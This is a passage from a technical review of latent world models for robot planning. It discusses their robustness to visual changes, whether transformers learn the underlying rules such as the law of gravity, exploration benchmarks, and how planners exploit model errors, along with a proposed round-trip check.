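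The team also tested the models on OGBench-Cube, a simulated task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their normal success rates under every change. LeWM performed fairly well with a recoloured or resized cube, but a new background colour or a camera turned by five degrees lowered its success rate to near the 48% that random actions achieve.

Nazirjonov and colleagues conclude that frozen pretrained features are an important source of robustness. This is plausible, since the encoders that produce those features were trained on far more varied images than Push-T contains. But the comparison does not isolate that cause, because LeWM differs from the other two models both in how its encoder was trained and in representing the whole scene as a single vector, which a new background can alter completely. The advantage of slots over patches is also uncertain,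 because the slot model used the newer DINO encoder.

Slot quality matters for ordinary planning. The team kept the design of the predictor and the planner fixed and swapped in slot encoders from successive stages of training. Planning success correlated at 0.96 with a measure of how cleanly the slots separated the objects, and levelled off once the separation was good.

### Training objectives under corruption and occlusion

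A frozen pretrained encoder is not enough by itself. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) compared four frozen video encoders of similar size. V-JEPA 2 and its successor V-JEPA 2.1 learned by predicting the latent states of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAEv2 by reconstructing hidden pixels. VideoPrism learned by matching videos with text and by a form of masked prediction.

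Each encoder had an identical predictor with 3.2 million parameters and an identical planner. The tests took place in Meta-World, a simulated environment for robot arms. The predictors trained on two tasks, opening a drawer and closing a door, and each condition had 30 trials per task. The disturbances were severe pixel noise, severe simulated snow, and small blocks that hid 30% of the video. A separate test had 40 trials of opening a window, a task the predictors had not trained on.

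| Encoder | Clean (%) | Noise (%) | Snow (%) | Occlusion (%) | New task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 98.3 | 41.7 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 87.5 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 96.7 | 18.3 | 26.7 | 21.7 | 85.0 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VideoPrism | 31.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 12.5 |

The gap between the V-JEPA encoders and the others is far too large to be due to chance. Latent prediction is a reasonable explanation, but the encoders also differ in their training videos, image resolution and clip length, and both successful ones come from the same family. DINO-WM's good results in Nazirjonov and colleagues' tests suggest that other kinds of pretraining can work too.

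Success rates differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. Under snow, V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 28 of 60 trials (46.7%). Alrasheed and colleagues report elsewhere that it closed the door in 28 of 30 trials, so it never opened the drawer. The average would therefore be a bad forecast for either task. Grasping a handle requires precision, whereas a door can be pushed shut from many positions.

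One of the study's controls deserves wider use. The team replaced the trained predictor with one that had random weights and changed nothing else. Under snow, success at closing the door fell from 28 of 30 trials to none, so the learned dynamics were essential. But with clean images, V-JEPA 2 closed the door 28 times with the trained predictor and 27 times with the random one. The planner could solve that task by moving greedily towards images that resembled the next subgoal, so a high score on it is not evidence of a good world model.

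The results also give further reason to doubt indirect measures. Over ten-step rollouts, the predictors on V-JEPA 2.1 and VideoMAEv2 misplaced the object by similar average distances, 29.7 and 31.0 millimetres, but their success rates on clean images were 98.3% and 35.0%. V-JEPA 2 had more accurate rollouts than V-JEPA 2.1 and a slightly better probe result for the object's position, yet it planned much worse under every disturbance. A stable latent state can also be misleading. In a separate test of recognising actions in 1,720 video clips, blanking out half of each clip left VideoPrism's latent states more than 98% similar to the originals, but its accuracy fell to 2.7%. V-JEPA 2.1's latent states changed more, yet it kept 46.1%.

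### Do new shapes always cause failure?

Nazirjonov and colleagues report that every model failed on new shapes, but in the table from Maes and colleagues, PLDM scored 52% with a new agent shape, about the same as with no change. Considering agent and block shapes separately resolves much of this conflict. The studies agree that models do poorly with new block shapes, which change how the block turns when pushed. The three models in the table scored between 8% and 14% on these. The agent's shape may matter less, especially on goals from random recordings, some of which may require little pushing. Nazirjonov and colleagues used goals from expert behaviour, grouped agent and block shapes together, and did not test PLDM. Even so, PLDM's 52% is hard to reconcile with its 18% for a new agent size, and the result needs to be replicated.

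The planner had much more help opening the window in Meta-World than pushing a new block in Push-T, which may explain why it succeeded at the first and failed at the second. In Meta-World it followed a series of subgoal images from an expert's demonstration of the task and made a new plan every three steps. In Push-T it had one goal image and carried out 25 steps before observing the scene again. The untrained-predictor results also cover only the drawer and the door, so it is unclear how much the learned dynamics contributed to opening the window. The window result is good evidence that V-JEPA's latent states remain useful in a new task, but weaker evidence that the predictor accurately modelled a mechanism different from a drawer or a door.

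### Planner settings and untested changes

Planning success depends on the search as well as the model, so a low score may reflect the planner's settings. A planner that received a new observation after every step might recover from errors that ruin a 25-step plan. More search does not always help, because it can also find more plans that succeed only in the model. For comparison, Alrasheed and colleagues ran the same test with an expert's replayed actions, which always succeeded, and with random actions, which never did. On OGBench-Cube, Maes and colleagues report 72% for LeWM and 62% for PLDM, but these scores are less impressive given that random actions scored 48% in Nazirjonov and colleagues' tests.

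In the LeWM paper, Maes and colleagues trained the model with three random seeds and found little difference in success. They tested all three versions on the same 50 trajectories, so the comparison measures variation between training runs but not between sets of goals.

The scores also only measure robustness to the changes tested. The tests change thirteen factors one at a time, which leaves all 78 possible pairs untested, and a new colour might be harmless alone but damaging in dim light. Changed physics, which camera images cannot reveal in advance, is a larger gap. The stable-worldmodel platform can alter mass, friction and gravity in some environments, but neither its published Push-T results nor the variations in *Better Slots, Better Worlds* include changes to friction or mass.

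A test can also resemble the training too closely. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained *Sword*, a video world model, on scenes that a style-transfer program had recoloured and relit. They tested it on a set in which half the episodes had new styles. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, rose from 22 to 120 for an earlier model but only from 18 to 33 for Sword. The new styles were absent from training but came from the same program as the training styles. The result supports training on varied scenes, but changes from another source would make a harder test.

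### Results on real robots

Researchers have measured far less on physical robots. Zholus and colleagues ran RoboJEPA on a Franka arm with two cameras, giving the planner a single image of the finished task. The largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% to lift it and 27% to pick it up and place it elsewhere. Success generally rose with model size, so the trend seen in simulation partly carried over to hardware. The experiment varied the model and the task but did not systematically vary the lighting, objects or physics.

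Most real-robot tests that change conditions in a controlled way use world-action models, which are policies that learn to predict future observations along with actions and usually act without searching through alternative plans. In *Robust-WAM* (2026), a Franka arm learned three tabletop tasks under white light and was then tested under purple and cyan light, with 25 trials per task and condition. A training method that emphasised the meaning of future scenes raised average success in coloured light from 57.3% to 80.0%. Success in white light was about the same with the method (82.7%) as without it (80.0%). Coloured light can still cause many failures in longer tasks. *LaWAM* (2026) reports 68% success at folding a towel under red, green or purple light, but only 24% at clearing a table, which requires eight subtasks in a row, even though training had included artificial colour changes.

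Other trials changed the objects and their surroundings. In *FLEX-π*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a two-armed robot unfamiliar objects and heavy clutter. Their policy lost 4.7 percentage points of task completion on average, while the strongest earlier policy lost 26.7. When they switched off the prediction of future images at run time, their policy lost only 4.1 points. Its robustness therefore seems to come from what it learned by predicting during training, with little or no help from predictions made while acting. The comparison used only 10 to 20 trials per task. *WLA³* (2026) reports an average success rate of 81.9% over six tasks with unseen object positions, lighting and backgrounds. This is 15.7 points above π0.5, a widely used robot policy.

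These scores are much higher than those in the Push-T table, but they do not show that planning with a latent world model is robust on real hardware. The policies had been trained on the same tasks with the same robots, and most of the changes did not alter the task's mechanics. The policies also did not rely on searching through predicted futures, which can lead a planner into states outside its model's training data.

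## Does accurate prediction show that a model has learned the rules of its world?

A model can get every familiar case right without having learned the underlying rules, because a shortcut may give the same answers as the rules wherever there are data. Maes and colleagues note that the usual benchmarks for world models often stay so close to the training data that a model could score well by learning either reusable dynamics or correlations. The difference is easiest to study in simple worlds whose rules the experimenters already know. Planetary orbits are the best-known example.

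### Two ways to predict an orbit

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Anyone who knows this can fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and read off the next one. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipse by a force:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The force determines the planet's acceleration $a$, which gives the next position $x_{t+1}$ after a short time $\Delta t$:

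$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a(x_t)\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends the path towards the sun. Repeating the calculation traces out Kepler's ellipse.

Newton's method and curve fitting give the same predictions on an undisturbed orbit, so testing a model on more of these orbits can't show which one it uses. Suppose a passing object knocks the planet off course. This is an intervention, because it changes the planet's velocity but not the law of gravity. Newton's method predicts correctly again once it has two positions from after the knock, but a curve fitted to 100 positions, nearly all from before the knock, still follows the old orbit.

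### Small new tasks reveal a model's assumptions

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict planets' next positions from their earlier ones in 10 million simulated solar systems. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets had not moved.

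To find out what the transformer had learned, the team used what they call an inductive bias probe. A learner with only a few examples has to fill in the remaining cases from its own assumptions, which are its inductive bias. The probe fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on a small new task whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, then checks how the model extrapolates. It repeats this with many tasks.

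The board game Othello gives the simplest version. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and the board is the state. Vafa and colleagues assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled sequences of moves, and collected its predictions $\hat{m}(x)$ for other sequences $x$. If $\phi(x)$ is the board that a sequence leads to, a model that reasons from the board should score highly on two measures:

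$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat{m}(x) \neq \hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big]$$

R-IB is high if the model gives similar outputs for the same board, regardless of the moves that led to it. D-IB is high if the model gives different outputs for different boards. A model that gave the same output for every board would score perfectly on R-IB but fail on D-IB.

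For the orbits, the state is the planets' relative positions, velocities and masses, and the correct answer to each of the 100 small tasks was a simple function of that state. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

The team then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force itself, using the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They also trained it on thousands of solar systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predicted forces. This produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same method recovered Newton's law all five times from a simple comparison model that was given the true state,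 so the task was possible with that information.

However, the transformer did not have quite the same information. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit around a much heavier sun, so the positions barely reveal the planet's mass, which Newton's formula requires. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the transformer two true forces from each test system. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion does reveal both masses. The formula this time was $F \propto m_1/e^r$. The force now weakens with distance, as it should, but the formula is still wrong, so hidden masses can't fully explain the error.

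### Half-right boards in Othello

The Othello experiments suggest that a model may learn which moves are legal instead of the full state of the board. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board, the models often produced a wrong board with exactly the right set of legal moves. They had been trained to predict moves, and many different boards allow the same ones. The transformer was also more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal moves.

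This partial knowledge was still useful. When fine-tuned to say which colour had more tiles, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for an identical network that had not first learned to predict moves. The transformer seems to have learned part of the state, though its accuracy at predicting moves did not show which part. Vafa and colleagues describe such models as relying on heuristics that fail to generalise, which seems too strong for a network that transfers this well to a question about the board.

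### Assumptions that lead to the force law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to three choices in the transformer's design. The first was how it represented positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a random starting vector, so the vectors of neighbouring bins were at first no more alike than those of distant bins. Training only partly corrected this. The best linear fit for recovering the coordinates from the trained vectors had an R² of 0.86, which is too imprecise for calculating distances to the sun, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates.

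With continuous coordinates, small errors built up over a rollout until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the past positions during training helped the model recover from its own errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate rollouts than bins at every training set size.

Even then the force law did not appear until the team changed the third choice, the number of past positions the model could see. They looked for the force and for the dimensions of the ellipse in the model's internal activity, using simple linear readouts:

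| Past positions visible | Fit for the force (R²) | Fit for the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Predicting an orbit from the force, as Newton did, requires only two positions. A model restricted to two positions had no long curve to fit, and it came to represent the force almost perfectly. The same kind of network given 100 positions represented the ellipse instead.

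The model with the longer memory was also more accurate at predicting far ahead, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. An engineer choosing between the two models by prediction error would therefore have picked the one that represented the force less well. This is stronger evidence against using prediction error to test understanding than the original failure, which might have been a fault of one design.

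The evidence that the short-memory model has learned Newton's law is weaker, because Liu and colleagues relied on readouts. Like the probes of LeWM's latent state, a readout can find information in a network but cannot show that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues had designed their fine-tuning test partly to avoid this weakness. Liu and colleagues also speculate that a model based on forces would handle radically new cases, but did not test one on any.

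Liu and colleagues' simulated suns also all had the same mass, which made the problem easier. Two positions give a planet's velocity but not the strength of the sun's pull, so a model would need at least a third to detect a heavier sun. The right length of memory depends on the physics, which Liu and colleagues already knew when they chose the length.

Together the two studies show that a transformer can predict orbits accurately with different internal models, and that its built-in assumptions influence which one it learns. A transformer can represent the force, but may not learn to do so from more data of the same kind. Restricting memory discourages shortcuts that rely on a long history, but not those that rely on colour. In Push-T, LeWM's predictor sees only the last three latent states, yet its planning still failed on recoloured backgrounds.

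### Explore first, then face a changed world

Fine-tuning and readouts require access to the model, and they are hard to apply to people. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, propose a test that uses only behaviour. In the first phase of their protocol, WorldTest, an agent explores an environment without a goal or reward. It can explore for as long as it chooses and reset the environment at any time. In the second phase, it performs a scored task in a modified version of the environment. The agent is told in advance what type of task to expect, but none of the details.

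AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 small grid worlds, with three tasks for each. Some worlds resemble arcade games, and others simulate things like growing plants. In the first task, the agent watches a sequence with parts of the picture hidden and chooses the correct final picture from six options. In the second, a rule changes partway through, and the agent has to report when. It gets full marks for the exact step, partial credit for a late answer and nothing for an early one. In the third, a planning task, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement without resetting.

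Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models from 2025. People scored 90.2%, and the best of the five, OpenAI's o3, scored 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, which the team tested later, scored 39.9%. It did best at planning (55.8%) and worst at detecting changed rules (19.8%). Even the planning score is modest, since an agent acting at random reached the goal about 40% of the time within 1,000 steps.

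The comparison somewhat favours people. About 20 people attempted each problem, and the team used the 80th-percentile score to exclude participants who made little effort, while each model had a single attempt. People also saw coloured grids, whereas the models read lists of colour names. These differences probably explain some of the gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

People and models also explored differently. People reset every environment at least once and often repeated similar actions afterwards, much as in a controlled experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 never reset 31 of the 43 environments. Models often kept to the rules they had inferred even when later observations contradicted them. Warrier and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the gap, though they did not test whether more resets would raise a model's score.

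### Newer models

This gap is out of date. The strongest models of late 2026 do extremely well on ARC-AGI-3, a related set of unfamiliar games in which an agent has to work out both the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% and, in a comparison at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote itself compact notes on each game's rules and objects. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. Several smaller models from the same autumn, including Claude Haiku 5.5, scored below 6%.

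These results show that leading models can learn new rules by exploring, at least in games with no randomness. They don't show how the same models would do on AutumnBench, where 17 of the 43 worlds involve randomness. ARC-AGI-3 also has no separate score for noticing that a known rule has changed, the task on which Claude Opus 4.6 did worst.

### Knowing a rule and using it

Two models that agree in all situations like those in training will score the same on held-out data. To tell them apart, a tester can pick cases where the candidate rules disagree, such as the planet after its knock or the CoinRun levels with the coin moved. If a model follows the right rule in those cases, we have reason to expect it to predict correctly in other situations that the rule governs, including ones nobody has tried. That no longer holds if a new cause appears, such as a magnet under the Push-T table.

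Someone must state the candidate rules before running such a test, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their method. This is feasible in Push-T, where the simulator contains the true mechanics, but no comparable list of rules exists for a kitchen or a busy road. In Push-T, a tester could fine-tune LeWM on a few examples of the turning force on the block and check whether it predicts that force correctly for new shapes.

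Knowing the rules also does not guarantee good behaviour. Warrier and colleagues built an agent that had the exact program behind each AutumnBench world, and it still scored well below people on all three tasks. In planning it searched only ten steps ahead, and in change detection it acted at random. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its written notes and 99.9%, under the same game rules, when the software around it also preserved its earlier reasoning.

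*ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the difference between knowing a rule and using it. One of its two test worlds is a small programming language with a misleading manual. For example, programs in this language silently alter whole numbers, so an instruction to print 100 prints 127. Ten AI systems ran experiments in the language over four rounds, then stated the rules they had found and solved 70 new tasks without tools. Each system went through the whole process three times. The best attempt, by Claude Opus 5, solved 89.0% of the tasks. Before the experiments, no attempt had solved more than 15.7%.

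Systems solved only 73.4% of tasks for which they had correctly stated every required rule. They still solved 34.6% of tasks for which they had stated a required rule wrongly, perhaps because they knew more than they reported or because a partial rule was enough. Practice also mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 69.5% of the tasks when given the complete, correct rules without exploring, but 88.1% in its best attempt at finding them itself. In the other test world, a system of formal logic, every AI system scored above 95% when simply given the rules.

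A tester therefore needs to examine, more than once, both the rules a model has learned and how it uses them. Kimi K3 attempted the programming language three times with the same manual and the same budget for experiments, and its final scores ranged from 5.7% to 79.0%.

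## Why does planning with a world model produce plans that fail?

A planner looks for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Some plans score well because they are good, and others because the world model is wrong about them. Choosing a plan or policy because of an error in its favour is called model exploitation. It can happen even in surroundings that match the training data exactly, and a longer search can make it worse.

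### Picking the best score favours lucky errors

Suppose a planner scores 300 equally good plans, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. No individual score is biased, but the planner keeps the plan with the best score, which is the one with the largest error in its favour. On average, that error is about 2.9 standard deviations. It would be about 1.5 with 10 plans, and about 3.8 with 9,000 independent plans, as many as LeWM's planner tries in a full search.

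Real plans are not equally good, so part of the winner's advantage is genuine. If true costs and errors are both normally distributed and independent of each other, the share of an apparent difference between two plans that is real is, on average,

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2}$$

where the two $\sigma$s are the standard deviations of the true costs and of the errors. At the start of a search, random plans range from useless to excellent, and most of the difference is real. Later the search narrows to similar plans whose true costs hardly differ. If the true costs then vary only a third as much as the errors do, only a tenth of any apparent advantage is real.

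Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, a paper on self-driving, prove a version that does not need normal distributions. Let $J(a)$ be the predicted score of plan $a$, with higher scores better, $J^*(a)$ its true score, and $e(a) = J(a) - J^*(a)$ the model's error. The planner picks $\hat{a}$, but the best plan is $a^*$. Since $J(\hat{a})$ is at least as high as $J(a^*)$, it follows that

$$J^*(a^*) - J^*(\hat{a}) \le e(\hat{a}) - e(a^*)$$

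The left side is the planner's loss from picking the wrong plan. If the errors average zero for every fixed plan, then $e(a^*)$ averages zero, so the planner overestimates the value of the plan it picks by at least this loss, on average. Decision analysts call this overestimation the optimizer's curse. The loss also depends on the errors at only two plans, so a low average error over the training data does little to limit it.

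A world model's errors tend to be largest for actions that are rare in its training data. A planner that favours actions whose outcomes the model greatly overestimates therefore tends to pick these rare actions, which puts the model in unfamiliar situations even when the environment has not changed. *What Should World Models Plan Over?* (2026) measures this effect by comparing a model's prediction error on recorded trajectories with its error on the actions a planner selects, and attributes the gap to model exploitation.

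### More search, worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* that a longer search can produce a worse plan. They compare planning to a known way of fooling image classifiers. They adjusted the colours in a mosaic of blocks until a classifier labelled it a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99, though it looked nothing like a cat. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. A planner adjusts actions in much the same way, so Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but it does not.

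Tian and colleagues used the released versions of DINO-WM and LeWM in their main experiments. They planned with DINO-WM in Wall, where an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, and with LeWM in TwoRoom, a similar task, and OGBench-Cube. The planner was the cross-entropy method with 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds. They executed the plan from every round, always from the same starting state and without replanning, whereas most evaluations execute only the final plan and then let the agent plan again.

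On Wall, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30. Extending the search to 60 rounds lowered it to 28%. The predicted cost fell throughout the first 30 rounds, while the true cost rose after the eleventh. The declines on the other tasks were small, from 68% to 64% on Cube (about eight of 200 problems) and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom (about six of 200).

The team also measured what share of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates was real. On Wall, it fell from 85% at round 10 to 44% at round 20. The selection effect would produce such a drop as the search narrows.

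To compare planners, they counted the problems that the plan from at least one round had solved, then calculated the share of these that the final plan failed. On Wall, the cross-entropy method solved 122 of 148 problems in at least one round, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122, or 52%. Across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, this loss was between 14% and 68% for seven and at most 8% for the other six. The measure is somewhat harsh, because a borderline problem that one plan in 30 solves by chance counts as a loss if the last plan fails. A loss of 7% or 8% may therefore have little to do with exploitation, but the loss on Wall is much too large to explain this way.

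Wall is an unusually bad case, however. Tian and colleagues traced this to a mismatch in the released recordings, where the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent. The planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. After further training on corrected positions, the final plan succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 42% after the same training on the original positions. Four of the seven bad combinations are on Wall, so the evidence for a wider problem rests mainly on Cube and Reacher. On Reacher, a task with a jointed arm, the planner lost 47% of the problems it had solved.

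The faulty labels are still a useful warning, because the plans failed even though the model's error on held-out data looked normal and the environment had not changed.

### Failed plans with ordinary predictions

One defence is to keep a plan's actions within the range of the training data. When Tian and colleagues limited every sampled action to that range, success on Wall rose from 39% to 52%, but the final plan still failed on 37% of the problems solved earlier. On Cube, only 3% of the actions had been out of range, and the limit did not reduce these failures. The model there was wrong about sequences of actions that were each within the range.

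Another defence is to flag suspicious predictions. The team tested several scores for doing this on problems that the planner had solved at some point. They measured how well each score separated later plans that failed from those that still worked, using AUROC, the probability that a score marks a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

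| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Scores based on the planned actions did no better than 0.63 on Wall and 0.56 on Cube. These results make sense because the planner searches for plans whose predicted ending looks like the goal, which is usually a familiar scene. On Cube, 95% of the adversarial plans had a predicted ending as close to the training data as a real image would be. A general novelty detector that examines only the predicted future therefore checks the part of the plan that the search has made look normal.

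### The round-trip check

Unlike an adversarial image, a plan comes with the actions that are supposed to produce its predicted states. Tian and colleagues use these actions to check each plan against its own prediction.

Before any planning, a small network learns to infer the actions between consecutive latent states, using pairs of states from the world model's training data. Each step of these world models covers five actions, and many different sets of five lead to the same place, so the network estimates only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom it estimated the sum accurately (an R² of 0.96), while a network trained to recover the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

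During planning, the world model rolls out each candidate as usual. The small network then reads a sum of actions back from each pair of consecutive predicted states, and the check compares it with the sum in the plan. The average squared mismatch over the $H$ steps is

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert g(\hat{z}_t, \hat{z}_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \rVert^2$$

where $g$ is the small network and $s(a_t)$ is the planned sum. The planner then ranks the candidates by a new cost:

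$$C_{\text{new}} = C + \beta \cdot r(a) \cdot \frac{\text{spread of } C}{\text{spread of } r}$$

Here $C$ is the usual predicted cost, and each spread is a standard deviation over the current candidates. The ratio of the spreads puts the two terms on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In Wall, a plan might contain very large actions while the model predicts only moderate movement. The network would infer moderate actions from that movement, and their mismatch with the planned actions would raise the plan's cost.

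The check works if the adversarial plan's mismatch exceeds the good plan's by enough to outweigh the advantage the model mistakenly gives the adversarial plan, so it does not have to identify every bad plan. The next table gives the results for all thirteen combinations, without replanning. MPPI is a planner similar to the cross-entropy method that weights its samples by their predicted cost, JEPA-WM is a third released world model, and PointMaze is a simple maze.

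| Model and task | Planner | Solved problems lost (%) | Final success (%) | With the check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68 | 24 | 55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 52 | 39 | 76 |
| LeWM, Reacher | Cross-entropy | 47 | 37 | 41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32 | 56 | 94 |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17 | 62 | 72 |
| LeWM, Cube | Cross-entropy | 16 | 64 | 79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 14 | 71 | 75 |
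| LeWM, Push-T | Cross-entropy | 8 | 82 | 81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 7 | 77 | 81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7 | 86 | 80 |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | Cross-entropy | 6 | 67 | 52 |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | Cross-entropy | 0 | 92 | 88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 0 | 100 | 92 |

The check raised the success rate in all seven bad combinations, five of them significantly, and added at most 3.1% to planning time on Wall and Cube. On Wall, the success rate was 76% with the check, compared with 56% and 61% for two simpler remedies, which were stopping the search at its best round and penalising plans on which five separately trained predictors disagreed.

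The check does not work as a default setting, though. Success fell in five of the six combinations that had lost few problems, in one case from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues recommend first executing the plans from every round on about 50 problems to see whether a planner needs the check, which requires a simulator or another setting where failure is safe. The check also helped only slightly on Reacher, probably because the effects of torques on a jointed arm do not simply add up over five actions.

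The check also helps less when the agent can replan. On Cube it still raised success from 70% to 81%. On Wall it made almost no difference (88% without it and 89% with it), because the standard test there stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and a second plan repairs many failures.

The small network is also a learned model, so a planner may be able to exploit its errors too. Some evidence for this is that success with the check fell from 76% to 65% when the team doubled the search on Wall to 60 rounds, although there was no similar drop on Cube.

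### Does the cross-entropy method resist model error?

Before these experiments, the cross-entropy method seemed fairly safe from exploitation. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared it with gradient-based planning, which starts from a random action sequence and repeatedly adjusts it in whatever direction lowers the predicted cost. The team planned with DINO-WM on 50 unseen PointMaze trajectories and tracked the predicted and true distances to the goal. Gradient-based planning lowered the predicted distance but not the true one. With the cross-entropy method, the two stayed practically equal, and the team wrote that the method "appears more robust to model error".

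That observation has held up in its original setting. When Tian and colleagues tested the same model and planner on PointMaze, the final plan lost none of the 50 problems. This result doesn't justify generalising to other models and tasks, since the same planner lost half of its solved problems on Wall.

The method executes the mean of its best candidates, which should help because errors that differ from one candidate to the next partly cancel out. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It compares two planners using JEPA-WM on 24 Push-T tasks, with both planners holding each sampled action for a whole model step. The cross-entropy method executed a mean and solved 21 tasks. Only 0.7% of its planned movements were outside the range of the training data, and its typical predicted cost of 0.075 was close to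 the 0.081 it achieved. The other planner executed its single best-scoring candidate and solved 6 tasks. 35.4% of its planned movements were outside the training range, and the true cost was four times the predicted one (0.535 against 0.132). The planners also use different search algorithms, so the averaging may not account for the whole difference.

Averaging the best candidate plans cannot remove an error they all share. If a model underestimates every movement by half, as DINO-WM did on Wall, the actions in all 30 plans are too large, and so is their mean.

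Many plans fail because the search missed a better plan, not because of exploitation. Yin and colleagues kept three world models, their cost functions and the amount of search fixed, and changed only how the cross-entropy method samples actions. The usual version draws five independent actions for each model step. These often cancel out, as when a push to the left is followed by one to the right, so the samples cover less ground than the training data do. The new version draws one action and repeats it five times. Over 1,188 episodes in Push-T, Wall and PointMaze, failures fell from 135 to 61.

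At least 55% of the original failures were therefore avoidable with the same model, or 38% at the lower end of the statistical estimate. In Push-T alone the figure was 34%. In 18 of JEPA-WM's 34 Push-T failures, the block was in place but the agent had stopped in the wrong spot. The new sampling left 5 failures of this kind. Yin and colleagues also count exploitation of the model's errors as a search failure, since another planner might have avoided it, so the 55% does not separate exploitation from other search failures. On the 24 Push-T tasks, the usual version already kept its plans within the training range, so the new sampling did not improve results there by avoiding unfamiliar actions. Plans within that range can still exploit a model's errors, as they did on Cube.

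An engineer can often tell the causes apart by comparing the plan's predicted cost with the cost it achieves. A high predicted cost for a failed plan suggests a poor search or a hard problem. If the predicted cost was low, the model was wrong about the plan, and more search may produce a worse plan.

### Reversed rankings

On Wall, the model gave a failing plan a lower cost than an earlier plan that worked. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, build a general theory on such reversed rankings. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the value of a policy $\pi$, meaning its expected total reward, in the real environment $T$, and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ its value in the world model $T'$. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

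$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

Under this definition, accuracy matters only through the ranking. A model that underestimates every policy's value by half is inaccurate but not exploitable.

The main theorem is that exploitation is nearly unavoidable when the set of policies is large enough to contain at least one policy and all slight adjustments to its action probabilities. On any such set, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the real environment does, or either the model or the environment gives every policy the same value.

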